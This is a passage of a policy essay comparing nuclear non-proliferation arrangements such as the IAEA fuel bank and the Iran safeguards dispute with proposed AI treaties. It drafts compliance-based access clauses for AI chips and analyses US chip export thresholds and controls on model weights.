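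An AI agency could adopt much of this. Ordinary requests, such as a crop-disease service or a modest amount of cloud compute, would go through without special conditions. A short list of sensitive areas, perhaps including very large training runs and biological models that could help design pathogens, would require inspections. The fellowship rule, which adds up small amounts of help, would also suit compute. However, unlike an enrichment plant, a cluster of GPUs looks much the same whatever it is used for, so the agency would have to check the use more closely than the equipment. It would also have to work faster than the IAEA's yearly timetable allows.

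The IAEA's procedure is fairer to the recipient than a club's because a board of member states decides disputed cases. But donors who pay for special projects can use their funding agreements to influence which states qualify. The UN Security Council can also intervene. After it ordered restrictions on nuclear supplies to Iran in Resolution 1737 of 2006, the IAEA (2007) had to examine its own cooperation with the country.

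### The fuel bank

The IAEA fuel bank serves states that can already buy nuclear fuel but fear losing their supply. Most power reactors use low-enriched uranium, which is not suitable for a bomb. Supporters hoped a guaranteed reserve would give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a bank of low-enriched uranium if others gave $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and it began operating in Kazakhstan in December 2019. The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium* puts its 90-tonne stock at about one full core for a 1,000-megawatt reactor.

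To draw on the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank, a state must show that exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant and that it cannot buy the uranium elsewhere. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA must have concluded in its latest report that the state diverted no declared nuclear material, and its board must not be considering any safeguards issue about the state.

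The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets these criteria. The state then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of replacing the uranium. The plant in Kazakhstan sends the uranium by train towards a factory that can turn it into fuel. The state may use it only in a power reactor, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's agreement.

Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, considers these conditions stricter than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. That seems right for the limits on what a buyer may do with the uranium, but qualifying to buy it is simpler because the state needs no additional protocol. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, notes that 14 of the board's 35 members belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement and that sceptical members used their influence to keep the conditions to a minimum. Buyers had votes on the board,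 and they got easier terms of entry than the suppliers might have set alone.

The bank also does not require a state to give up its right to enrich uranium. But Ta (2012), a Vietnamese researcher, had believed that it did, and found that many specialists in developing countries believed the same. He attributed the belief partly to pressure from supplier governments in other negotiations. An AI treaty would need to say explicitly that a state keeps its claim to chips when it accepts a service.

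The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes the host plant as saying that no state had asked for the uranium since the bank opened. This could mean the market works, which is what the IAEA wants, since the bank is a last resort. It also means nobody has tested how quickly the bank would respond in a real political crisis.

### Can a supplier switch off a right?

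A service that a foreign company or government can end whenever it likes is closer to a favour than a right. Rajaraman's *Despite qualms, fuel banks hold promise* describes the same fear about nuclear fuel, that producers would use it to blackmail buyers. Ta pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had just tightened its guidelines, and asked who could guarantee that suppliers would not do the same with a fuel bank.

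Dennis and colleagues see several ways this could happen with AI. A government could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could wait until a country's hospitals and tax offices relied on a model and threaten to cut them off. Even a sincere safety condition can give suppliers more power over how other countries use the technology.

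A service can be valuable even if a country depends on others for it. Harvey notes that most countries with nuclear power buy enriched uranium from abroad and that the market is generally reliable. But a reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, so the government has time to find another supplier, while a hospital that loses access to an AI model may have a problem within minutes.

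A treaty could create a pooled reserve, and the fuel bank shows that an international body can own one and decide who can draw on it. Uranium keeps for many years in storage, but stored AI chips would lose value every year, so an AI reserve would have to be a working data centre that kept some capacity free or could interrupt less urgent customers. It would also need a compatible model ready to run. The fuel bank replaces a supply that has failed, so a similar AI reserve would not help an island that had never obtained access.

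Some supplier states also wanted to approve each transfer from the uranium bank, according to Rauf, but IAEA staff objected that a reserve would not be credible if the original seller could block its use. An AI reserve stocked with American chips would face the same problem, because US export law can apply to a chip after its first sale. The exporting government would have to agree in advance that the reserve could serve any state that met the treaty's criteria.

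Having several suppliers protects a buyer from one supplier's bankruptcy, technical failure or sudden price rise. It protects much less against a political refusal if all the suppliers belong to the same club, because members consult one another about refused sales. A supplier outside the club would be more independent, though the buyer might then depend on that supplier's government instead. Perhaps the best backup is an openly published model stored on local computers, which no foreign company can turn off, though it may be older and weaker than the service it replaces.

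Regional centres, like the GPU pools proposed at the Bridgetown summit, would give the host country power over its neighbours. Kazakhstan accepted limits on similar power when it agreed to host the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. It leases the building to the IAEA for one euro a year, the agency owns the uranium, and the plant's staff need permission to enter except in an emergency. The agreement took almost three and a half years to negotiate. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA also needed a transit agreement with Russia's state nuclear company. A regional data centre would likewise depend on the host's electricity and on cables that cross other countries.

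Shared ownership does not guarantee shared control. When Harvey wrote in 2011, Russia's state nuclear company held 80 per cent of an international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia, and companies from Kazakhstan and Ukraine held 10 per cent each. New members could buy some of the Russian shares, but Russia would always keep a majority. Members of an AI centre would need voting rules that stopped the largest contributor from acting alone to cut off another member.

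Contracts that limit withdrawal may help most, provided that governments sign them as well as companies, because a company cannot keep a promise of service if its government orders it to stop. To address this problem for nuclear fuel, Britain proposed an "enrichment bond" in 2007, which the IAEA's board approved in 2011. Under the bond, the supplier government legally commits itself to issue the export licences if the IAEA certifies that the buyer has met the agreed conditions. Harvey notes that no court could punish a supplier government that broke its promise, but the IAEA's certificate would make it hard for that government to claim that the buyer was at fault.

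An AI bond could work in the same way for rented compute or model access, with the conditions for certification set out in the access clause. It could also require suppliers to give several months' notice before ending a service, and to compensate customers for the cost of switching if they gave less notice. Suppliers would need an exception for emergencies, since they should not have to keep serving a customer that is carrying out a cyberattack. The bond could limit that exception to the account involved, so that a supplier could block a hacking group at once without cutting off the country's hospitals.

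## Writing an access clause that depends on compliance

An AI treaty modeled on Britain's enrichment bond would need an access clause that sets the conditions for a buyer's certificate and names a body to check whether the buyer meets them. The chemical and biological weapons conventions promise exchange for peaceful purposes, but their cooperation articles do not name a body to decide whether a buyer's purpose is peaceful.

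### The cooperation articles of the two weapons conventions

Under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, every party undertakes to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and has a right to take part in it. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help to develop the science further, for example to prevent disease. That phrase puts more of the duty on richer states, though each state can decide for itself whether it qualifies. Parties must avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development when they carry out the convention. The article does not mention trade restrictions between parties.

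The article has mostly led to voluntary help. According to *International Cooperation and Assistance*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, a 2011 review conference created a database where governments can request or offer assistance. Donors also pay for officials from developing countries to attend meetings in Geneva. A state that cannot get a licence for a fermenter can post a request in the database, but nobody has to answer it.

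Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes similar promises and adds rules on trade. Under the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site (*Article XI*), parties may not maintain among themselves "any restrictions, including those in any international agreements", that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention and would impede peaceful trade in chemicals. They may not use the convention to justify measures it does not provide for or permit. Each party must also review its trade regulations to make them consistent with the convention's purpose.

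The dispute between the non-aligned states and the Australia Group is largely about the meaning of "incompatible". A licence requirement for an unscheduled chemical clearly impedes trade, if only a little. Whether it is incompatible with the convention depends on how far a government must go to obey Article I, which forbids it to help anyone make chemical weapons. The OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, calls serving both aims, trade and the prevention of chemical weapons, "a very delicate balancing-act".

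The ban on using the convention as grounds for other measures probably gives the critics a better argument. The Australia Group's members say their controls carry out the convention, but their lists include chemicals that are not in the convention's schedules. The members can reply that Article I permits any control that keeps ingredients away from a weapons programme. Article XI appoints no one to choose between these readings, and each party reviews its own regulations.

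Under the chemical convention, a party with doubts about another can ask for a challenge inspection anywhere on that party's territory, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a page from India's chemical weapons authority. The biological convention has no inspectors. Its parties can consult one another or, as UNODA notes, ask the UN Security Council to investigate, which any of the Council's five permanent members can veto. But even under the chemical convention, a supplier can refuse a sale without first asking for an inspection. A clean inspection does not give the buyer a right to a licence, though an AI treaty could create that right.

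### What the AI drafts promise

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a ban on AI systems whose training takes more than 10²⁴ operations. In Article VII, each party promises to work in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. Because the benefits would go to the whole world, a state would gain no extra claim to them by joining, and no party would owe anything to another in particular. The ban also covers using and transferring models above the limit. GPT-4's training took about twenty times that many operations, so the shared benefits would have to come from models below the limit unless the parties later raised it.

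Miotti's treaty would do little to restrain a supplier club. Parties could add their own regulations if these did not interfere with treaty obligations, and it would be hard to show that an export control interfered with a promise to work on sharing benefits.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the draft, an international agency would authorise and track every sale of AI chips. By default, it would approve sales between parties to the treaty and refuse sales to anyone else. This access is meant as an incentive to join.

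The draft has no such presumption for chip-making equipment, even between parties. The agency would first assess the risk that the buyer would divert the equipment or leave the treaty. The drafters reason that chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a country could join, use the equipment to build a chip industry and then withdraw. A party that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and, under the draft's *Article XV*, surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

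This is the strongest promise of chips in any of these proposals, but it seems to bind only the agency. Nothing in the draft obliges an exporting government to let its companies sell. Buyers would also have to accept heavy monitoring. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be at a declared site under continuous checks, and the island's two thousand H100s are 125 times that limit. If the agency could not tell whether the chips were doing forbidden work, the owner would have to switch them off. A party could therefore follow every rule and still lose the use of its chips because the inspectors' methods were inadequate.

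*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training while preserving access to current beneficial applications. That protects countries that already use AI widely, but a country with few AI services would need a promise of new ones.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would tie access to conduct more directly by requiring importing states to comply with an international agency's safeguards. The rule would apply only to large quantities of the most advanced chips. Belfield expects loss of access to work as a sanction because chips go out of date too quickly for any country to stockpile them for long.

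He concedes that critics could accuse the agreement, like the nuclear treaty, of dividing states unfairly into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He adds that large buyers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent it. He replies that American controls already restrict chips, and his agreement would at least offer a way to lift the restrictions. This answer is good for a state that already faces refusals, but weaker for one that can now buy chips freely and would have to start qualifying.

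### The parts of a conditional clause

A clause that makes access depend on compliance must specify what right it grants, what condition applies, who determines that a breach has occurred and how strong the evidence must be. It must also specify what the buyer loses after a breach, how the buyer can regain access, and what the buyer can claim if access is wrongly refused.

| Part of the clause | Miotti | *If Anyone Builds It* draft | Belfield |
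|---|---|---|---|
| Right | None for a particular state | Presumed approval of chip sales between parties | Permission to import large quantities of advanced chips |
| Condition | None | Membership and monitoring | Compliance with the agency's safeguards |
| Who finds a breach | The parties, until they create an agency | An executive council of 15 states | The agency monitors, but the final decision-maker is unclear |
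| Standard of proof | None | "Credible evidence" for the use of force, none for lesser measures | None |
| What the buyer loses | No rule | Possibly its AI hardware, with sanctions as well | New supplies of advanced chips |
| How access returns | No rule | No general rule | Member states reassess |
| Claim after a wrongful refusal | Negotiation | A complaint to the council, which can reprimand the exporter | None |

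Some gaps are to be expected, since two of these texts are illustrative treaty drafts and the third is an outline. But most of the gaps concern what happens after an accusation, when a buyer would most need the clause.

Access should depend on conditions that the buyer controls and an inspector can check. A government can keep a register of chip serial numbers and open its data centres to inspectors, but it cannot guarantee that smugglers will never use its ports.

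The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Inspectors can rarely prove that a country has no hidden data centre, so a buyer that has to prove its innocence will lose most disputes over one. But if the accuser has to prove guilt, a careful cheat can keep buying. A treaty could divide the burden by requiring the accuser to show that chips are missing and the buyer then to account for them.

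A buyer should lose access in proportion to its breach. A late inventory might justify a delay in the next shipment, while proven diversion might justify a ban on all new chips. Neither would justify cutting off a scan-reading service that nobody can turn into a weapon. The buyer also needs a list of steps for recovering access and a deadline for the inspectors to respond. Otherwise, recovery will depend on the exporters' goodwill.

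A buyer who was wrongly refused a licence will usually want it, but if it comes two years late, the buyer may no longer want the chips. The clause should therefore provide for compensation as well.

### Iran's safeguards dispute

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme between 2003 and 2006 is a useful test case because Iran claimed a treaty right while the IAEA was uncovering breaches. Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In February 2003 it acknowledged that it was building two uranium enrichment plants at Natanz. By November it had admitted to developing centrifuges for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12.

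In its report that month, the IAEA listed many failures by Iran to declare nuclear material and sites. Iran had enriched small amounts of uranium, separated a little plutonium and concealed much of this work. The agency had so far found "no evidence" linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme, but because of the concealment it needed more time before it could conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful. The NPT did not settle which of these two findings should decide Iran's access to nuclear technology.

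Iran relied on the right to peaceful use in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France, Germany and Britain demanded "objective guarantees" against military use and urged Iran to give up enrichment, as Langenbach recounts in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Article IV right depends on conformity with Articles I and II. Iran's proven failures concerned safeguards, which come under Article III, so it could argue that it still had the right. Its critics could answer that a government that had hidden enrichment for so long had given no one reason to believe it was obeying Article II, which bans acquiring nuclear weapons. No court ruled on the question.

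The IAEA's board of governors responded to Iran's safeguards breaches with a resolution on 26 November 2003. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) "strongly deplores" the breaches but makes no formal finding of non-compliance. It also recognises the right to peaceful nuclear energy and welcomes Iran's decision to suspend enrichment voluntarily.

The finding came 22 months later, when the IAEA's board resolved on 24 September 2005 that the failures described in the 2003 report amounted to non-compliance. By then the agency's head had reported good progress in correcting them. But Iran had resumed making feed material for enrichment, breaking off part of a suspension that the resolution called "voluntary, non legally binding". Iran could reasonably complain that it was being penalised for ending a voluntary measure. The board could reply that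 it had held back the finding while Iran cooperated, and that inspectors still could not rule out undeclared material.

The board also urged Iran to give inspectors access to individuals, procurement papers and some military workshops, which was more than its safeguards agreement and the additional protocol formally required. In February 2006 the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council and, according to RFE/RL's *IAEA Final Resolution*, now deemed a renewed suspension "necessary". That July the Council made suspension a legal duty in Resolution 1696, and in December it added sanctions in Resolution 1737. Suspension had gone from voluntary to compulsory in less than three years, without any amendment to the NPT.

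The votes only partly support Iran's complaint of unfair treatment. In September 2005, 22 states voted for the finding, 12 abstained and only Venezuela voted against. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) called the result evidence of "pressure by certain powers" and of a lack of consensus. The abstentions do show unease, but the majority included Ghana, Ecuador, Peru and Singapore. The Arms Control Association pointed out that every non-aligned state on the board except Venezuela supported the resolution or abstained.

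The majority for reporting Iran in February 2006 was larger, at 27 to 3 with 5 abstentions (Iran Watch, 2006). Russia and China, which had abstained in September, voted in favour. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* describes this change as significant because both countries have a veto in the Council.

Restoring Iran's normal standing took much longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) records that Iran and the IAEA agreed in August 2007 on a plan to resolve the outstanding questions, and the agency gave its final assessment in December 2015. Iran caused much of the delay by refusing to answer questions about possible military work. But even a cooperative state would have had no fixed list of steps that would end the matter.

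The board made a new finding of non-compliance against Iran on 12 June 2025, and the draft that PBS quoted treated the agency's "inability" to give assurance as itself a question for the Security Council. Israel, later joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month. According to the Congressional Research Service, inspectors have been unable to work at the attacked sites since then, and have stopped almost all their other work in Iran since a second attack began on 28 February 2026.

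On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions (The Express Tribune, 2026). Iran's first vice president called the decision "the epitome of double standards", according to Rudaw.

An access clause needs a rule for when inspections become impossible. If a certificate lapsed automatically whenever inspectors could not visit, one state could end another's access by bombing the site. But if it never lapsed, a government could use an attack as cover for moving the chips. The treaty could pause new deliveries without recording a breach and set a date by which the buyer must offer inspectors safe access.

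### Three model clauses and one disputed order

The simplest model clause gives every party access without conditions:

> Each Party shall license the export of AI chips to any other Party.

A clause that leaves the judgment to each supplier could read:

> Each Party shall facilitate the exchange of AI chips with other Parties for peaceful purposes. A Party may refuse an export that, in its judgment, carries a significant risk of diversion.

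This is close to current practice, such as the case-by-case review that American officials now give to H200 sales to China.

Certified access takes more words, because the text has to provide for a dispute:

> A Party with a current certificate of compliance has the right to an export licence for AI chips that it will install at inspected sites. The Agency shall withdraw a certificate only if it finds that the Party has probably diverted chips or has blocked an inspection, and only after the Party has had a chance to answer the evidence. An exporting Party that suspects diversion may hold a shipment for up to 60 days while it gives its evidence to the Agency. Withdrawal of a certificate stops new shipments of chips but not medical or emergency services. The Agency shall restore the certificate within 30 days of confirming that the Party has corrected the breach. A certified Party that does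 not receive a licence within 90 days may go to arbitration, and the arbitrators may order the exporting Party to grant the licence or pay compensation.

Suppose the island already has 500 H100s at an inspected site and orders 2,000 more. Inspectors count the chips and find 40 missing. The island's government says technicians scrapped them after a flood, but it has no disposal records. The exporting government has an intelligence report that the chips went to a military laboratory abroad, but will not reveal the source.

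Forty chips are enough to matter but too few to train a leading model. The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty estimates that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, 40 would need nearly ten months for the same work and about sixteen years to match the computation used to train GPT-4.

Under the unconditional clause, the island wins because only its status as a party matters. The exporter must license the 2,000 chips even if its intelligence is correct. It could argue that general treaty law lets a state suspend its duties after another party's serious breach, but it would have to establish the breach, and the clause gives it no procedure for that. More likely, the exporter would never have signed, or it would refuse the license anyway and accept the complaint, in which case the island would win its case but get no chips.

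If each supplier judges compliance for itself, the exporter can refuse the island's order without showing anyone the intelligence report. It would not have to look at the island's disposal records if they turned up a month later. A no-undercut rule would oblige other club members to consult before approving the order, so they would probably refuse as well. The exporter could also approve a larger order from an ally with the same number of missing chips. But if the report is true, this clause stops the dangerous sale fastest and protects the exporter's source.

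With certified access, the result depends on what the agency finds during the 60 days. Its staff could interview the technicians, search for the scrapped hardware and ask customs services abroad about the serial numbers. If they found the hardware, the exporter would have to license the order. If they found shipping papers for the 40 chips, the island would lose its certificate and the exporter would win, though the hospitals would keep any scan-reading service they already had.

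The agency might find neither. Under the current model clause, the island would then get its 2,000 chips because nobody had shown that diversion was probable. Few exporters would accept that while 40 chips remained unexplained. Drafters could address this by making accurate records a separate condition with a lighter penalty. The island would be in breach for failing to document the disposal, and it would receive the new chips in batches of a few hundred while inspectors confirmed that its records were now in order.

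The secret report is harder to handle. The exporter could show it to a few agency staff, who would give the island a summary that hid the source. Some governments would still keep their best intelligence to themselves, so the agency would certify a few buyers that it should have refused. Exporters would have to accept these mistakes in return for inspectors in every buyer's data centres.

### Who controls the certificate

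Both sides could try to capture the certifying body. Exporters would supply much of its money, expertise and intelligence, while buyers might outnumber them and vote to certify one another. In the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the executive council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the Security Council. Most decisions need a simple majority, and ten members make a quorum. If only ten came, the five permanent members and one other could decide a case. Those five rarely agree on much, and none would have a veto, but a small buyer would still worry about that possibility.

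Countries can also vote for reasons unrelated to compliance. India voted against Iran in 2005 and 2006, while it was negotiating the civil nuclear agreement with the United States that later led to its exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. India may have judged the evidence as most of the board did, and the voting record cannot show why it voted as it did. But a buyer that lost its chips in such a vote would suspect that a member had traded its vote for something else.

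The best protection is to separate fact-finding from politics. Inspectors would publish a finding, and the council could overturn it only by a two-thirds vote with written reasons. The exporter and the buyer in the dispute would not vote. The IAEA's fuel bank already leaves a similar decision to the agency's director general, under criteria that the board has approved. States would still have some political influence because they choose the director, but a government that wanted to change a finding would have to do so in public.

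Blocking is a different danger, and it depends mostly on what happens when the council can't agree. If a certificate stays valid until the council withdraws it, a cheating state can keep its certificate with just enough allies to prevent a decision. If the certificate expires each year unless the council renews it, exporters can end a buyer's access by withholding their votes. Under the two-thirds rule, the inspectors' finding would take effect unless the council overturned it, so a deadlock would favour neither side.

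Under a rule of this kind, members of the World Trade Organization adopt the judgments of its dispute panels unless every member agrees not to. The United States still blocked the system by refusing to approve new appeal judges, and since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few to hear a case. An AI agency should therefore let officials stay in office until their successors take over.

### Conditions added after signature

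Excluded states have good reason to fear that the conditions for access will become stricter once they have joined. The nuclear suppliers added conditions that the NPT does not contain, and the demands on Iran grew during the dispute. With AI, stricter conditions are harder to prevent, because some conditions must change to remain useful. Under Miotti's draft, the parties are expected to review their compute limit every year, since better algorithms will let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. In the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the agency's head can change the main technical limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it.

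A treaty could let such numbers change quickly while protecting the basic terms of access. It could include a rule like this:

> No Party shall, alone or with others, make an export to a certified Party depend on a condition that the Conference of the Parties has not approved.

The words "alone or with others" would cover conditions that members of a supplier club adopt together, much as Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers restrictions in "any international agreements". The AI clause would be clearer because a government would only have to check whether the parties had approved the condition, not decide whether it was "incompatible" with the treaty.

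The effect would depend on how the parties gave their consent. If every party had to agree, one buyer with something to hide could block a sensible inspection rule. With a two-thirds vote, a minority would have to accept conditions it had opposed, but the treaty's members as a whole would have set those conditions, not only the sellers.

The nuclear record roughly illustrates the difference. The parties to the NPT endorsed the suppliers' 1992 demand for comprehensive safeguards, so it would probably have passed under either rule. A demand for the additional protocol would have failed if every party had to agree, because Egypt and Brazil objected. It might pass a two-thirds vote today, since about three quarters of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had a protocol in force at the end of 2024. But some governments that accept the protocol for themselves might oppose making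 it a condition for everyone.

Suppliers would also need a way to act on a sudden danger, such as a new method of hiding a training run from inspectors. The treaty could let them impose a condition that would lapse after six months unless the parties approved it. Existing contracts could keep their original terms unless the agency confirmed that the danger affected them. The treaty would have to stop suppliers from repeatedly renewing the same temporary condition.

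The consent rule would bind only governments that had joined the treaty. If the United States belonged to the club but not to the treaty, it could still attach any condition to a sale of Nvidia chips. Because the club's common guidelines require consensus, a member that had joined the treaty could block that condition from them and keep licensing its own companies' exports on the agreed terms. The no-undercut rule would have to allow these sales, or the member could break a commitment to the club by keeping its promise to the buyer.

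## Listed thresholds and catch-all controls for AI chips and models

An AI treaty that lets exporting countries change technical limits quickly depends on how well they set those limits. Governments have two main ways to decide which exports need a licence. A listed threshold is a published technical value, and any item above it goes on the control list. A catch-all control covers unlisted items when the exporter knows, or officials have told it, that the use or the user is dangerous. The United States applies both to AI chips. The two gave different results in April 2025, when officials used a letter to stop sales of a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay off the list.

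### How the US list measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists AI chips under an entry numbered 3A090, whose wording appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The entry relies on two measures, total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance, or TPP, combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

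> TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. TPP is therefore the advertised trillions of operations per second times the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

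Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's processor silicon, known as the die. Only dies with the three-dimensional transistors that advanced factories make count towards the area. The entry has two classes:

- 3A090.a, the stricter class, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.
- 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92.

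Chips that nobody designs or markets for data centres, such as gaming cards, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800.

According to Nvidia, the H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has a die of 814 square millimetres. Its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and its density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4. The table shows the same calculation for the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, and for the H20, which Nvidia made for China.

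| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Die (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Listed, 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Listed, 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Not listed |

The H20 would have been on the list if it had been 1.4 per cent faster. Its very large die also kept it off the list. Nvidia used one the size of the H100's and left most of its computing power switched off. At the same speed, any die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have raised the performance density to at least 3.2 and put the chip in 3A090.b.

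Different limits have applied to sales to China and Macau since January 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory chips, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They presume refusal for chips that reach either limit. The H200 is below both, with the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but it still needs a licence because the change took nothing off the list.

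AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS gives as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000. Its TPP is less than 1 per cent below the limit, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit products already on sale. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits.

The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. A Chinese company is therefore more likely to get a licence for H200s at a site in Shanghai than at one in Kuala Lumpur.

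### Why thresholds fail

When a threshold is published, manufacturers know exactly what they may still sell. The first US rule on AI chips, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), listed a chip only if it had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. Nvidia made versions of its chips with the same arithmetic speed but slower links, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, in a final run of about two months. That is close to the number of chips the imaginary island ordered for its hospitals and hurricane forecasts.

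In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect bandwidth test. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it replaced the old paragraph with the simpler classes .a and .b. The list now covered the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the new thresholds. Nvidia also made a version of its 2022 gaming card, the RTX 4090, for China that fell below them. It was about a tenth slower, with a TPP of about 4,700 instead of about 5,300.

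The January 2026 policy makes this harder to repeat because it limits a chip's sales in China to half of its American sales, so the limit for a chip made only for China would be zero. A club could adopt a version of this rule, without a tariff or any reference to American customers, by giving easier terms only to products that also sell widely among its members.

Buyers can also join many small chips together. BIS uses a density test to cover these chips. A chip that is a quarter of an H100 has a quarter of the TPP but the same density, 19.4, so it is still listed. But the density test doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600. A chip that is a tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,583 and would not be listed. Ten of them would not quite match an H100, because data moves more slowly between chips than within one, and the buyer would pay for extra memory, links and electricity. Some buyers will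 pay these extra costs. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, introduced in 2025, joins 384 of its Ascend processors to make up for each one's slower speed.

The list also depends on honest specifications. A factory that makes a chip for another company can measure its size but may not know how fast it will run. BIS therefore presumes that advanced processors leaving a factory or packaging plant belong in 3A090.a unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The manufacturer can rely on figures from a designer that BIS has approved. Under the 2025 text, it can also show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a limit that rises in steps to 40 billion by 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule narrowed these options when the designer is neither approved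 nor authorised. The presumption closes a gap, but a new chip designer in a country that BIS doesn't trust now has to persuade the factory as well as its customers.

Even a threshold set in good faith becomes outdated as hardware improves. When BIS set the line at a TPP of 4,800 in 2022, the A100 was just above it and already two years old. By 2024 the B200 had a TPP of more than 35,000. If the line never moves, it will eventually cover ordinary office equipment. One remedy is a timetable for raising the number, as with the transistor limit, but a timetable written in 2025 has to rely on guesses about the chips of 2029.

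Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to tighten limits, because they let developers do more with chips below the threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. That is roughly a threefold reduction each year. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the yearly reduction had reached about fourfold. A training run that needs 9,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years at the first rate and fewer than 600 at the second. A club would therefore have good reasons to raise its limit for a single chip and lower its limit for the total that one buyer can collect.

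### Controls on model weights

In January 2025 BIS extended the list from chips to trained models, with a new entry, 4E091, in the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights of closed models, which developers keep private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so that companies would not need a licence to send a customer a model worse than one the customer could download.

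The control never took effect in practice. BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months later, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. A narrower restriction survives in the licence terms for chips like the H200. If a Chinese buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass weights trained on those chips to users not disclosed in the application unless BIS agrees.

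The exemption for published weights was unavoidable, but it meant that a company that could not get a licence to send its model to one foreign hospital could lawfully have published the same weights for everyone. A weight control therefore works only while developers have their own reasons for keeping models private. Most leading American developers do, because they sell access to their models.

The value of the control then depends on how soon an open model catches up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If officials refused to let a developer install a new closed model on the island's own servers, the island could probably download an open model of similar general ability four months after the closed model's release. If the officials took 90 days from the release to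 decide, the refusal would delay the island's access to that level of ability by about one month beyond the review.

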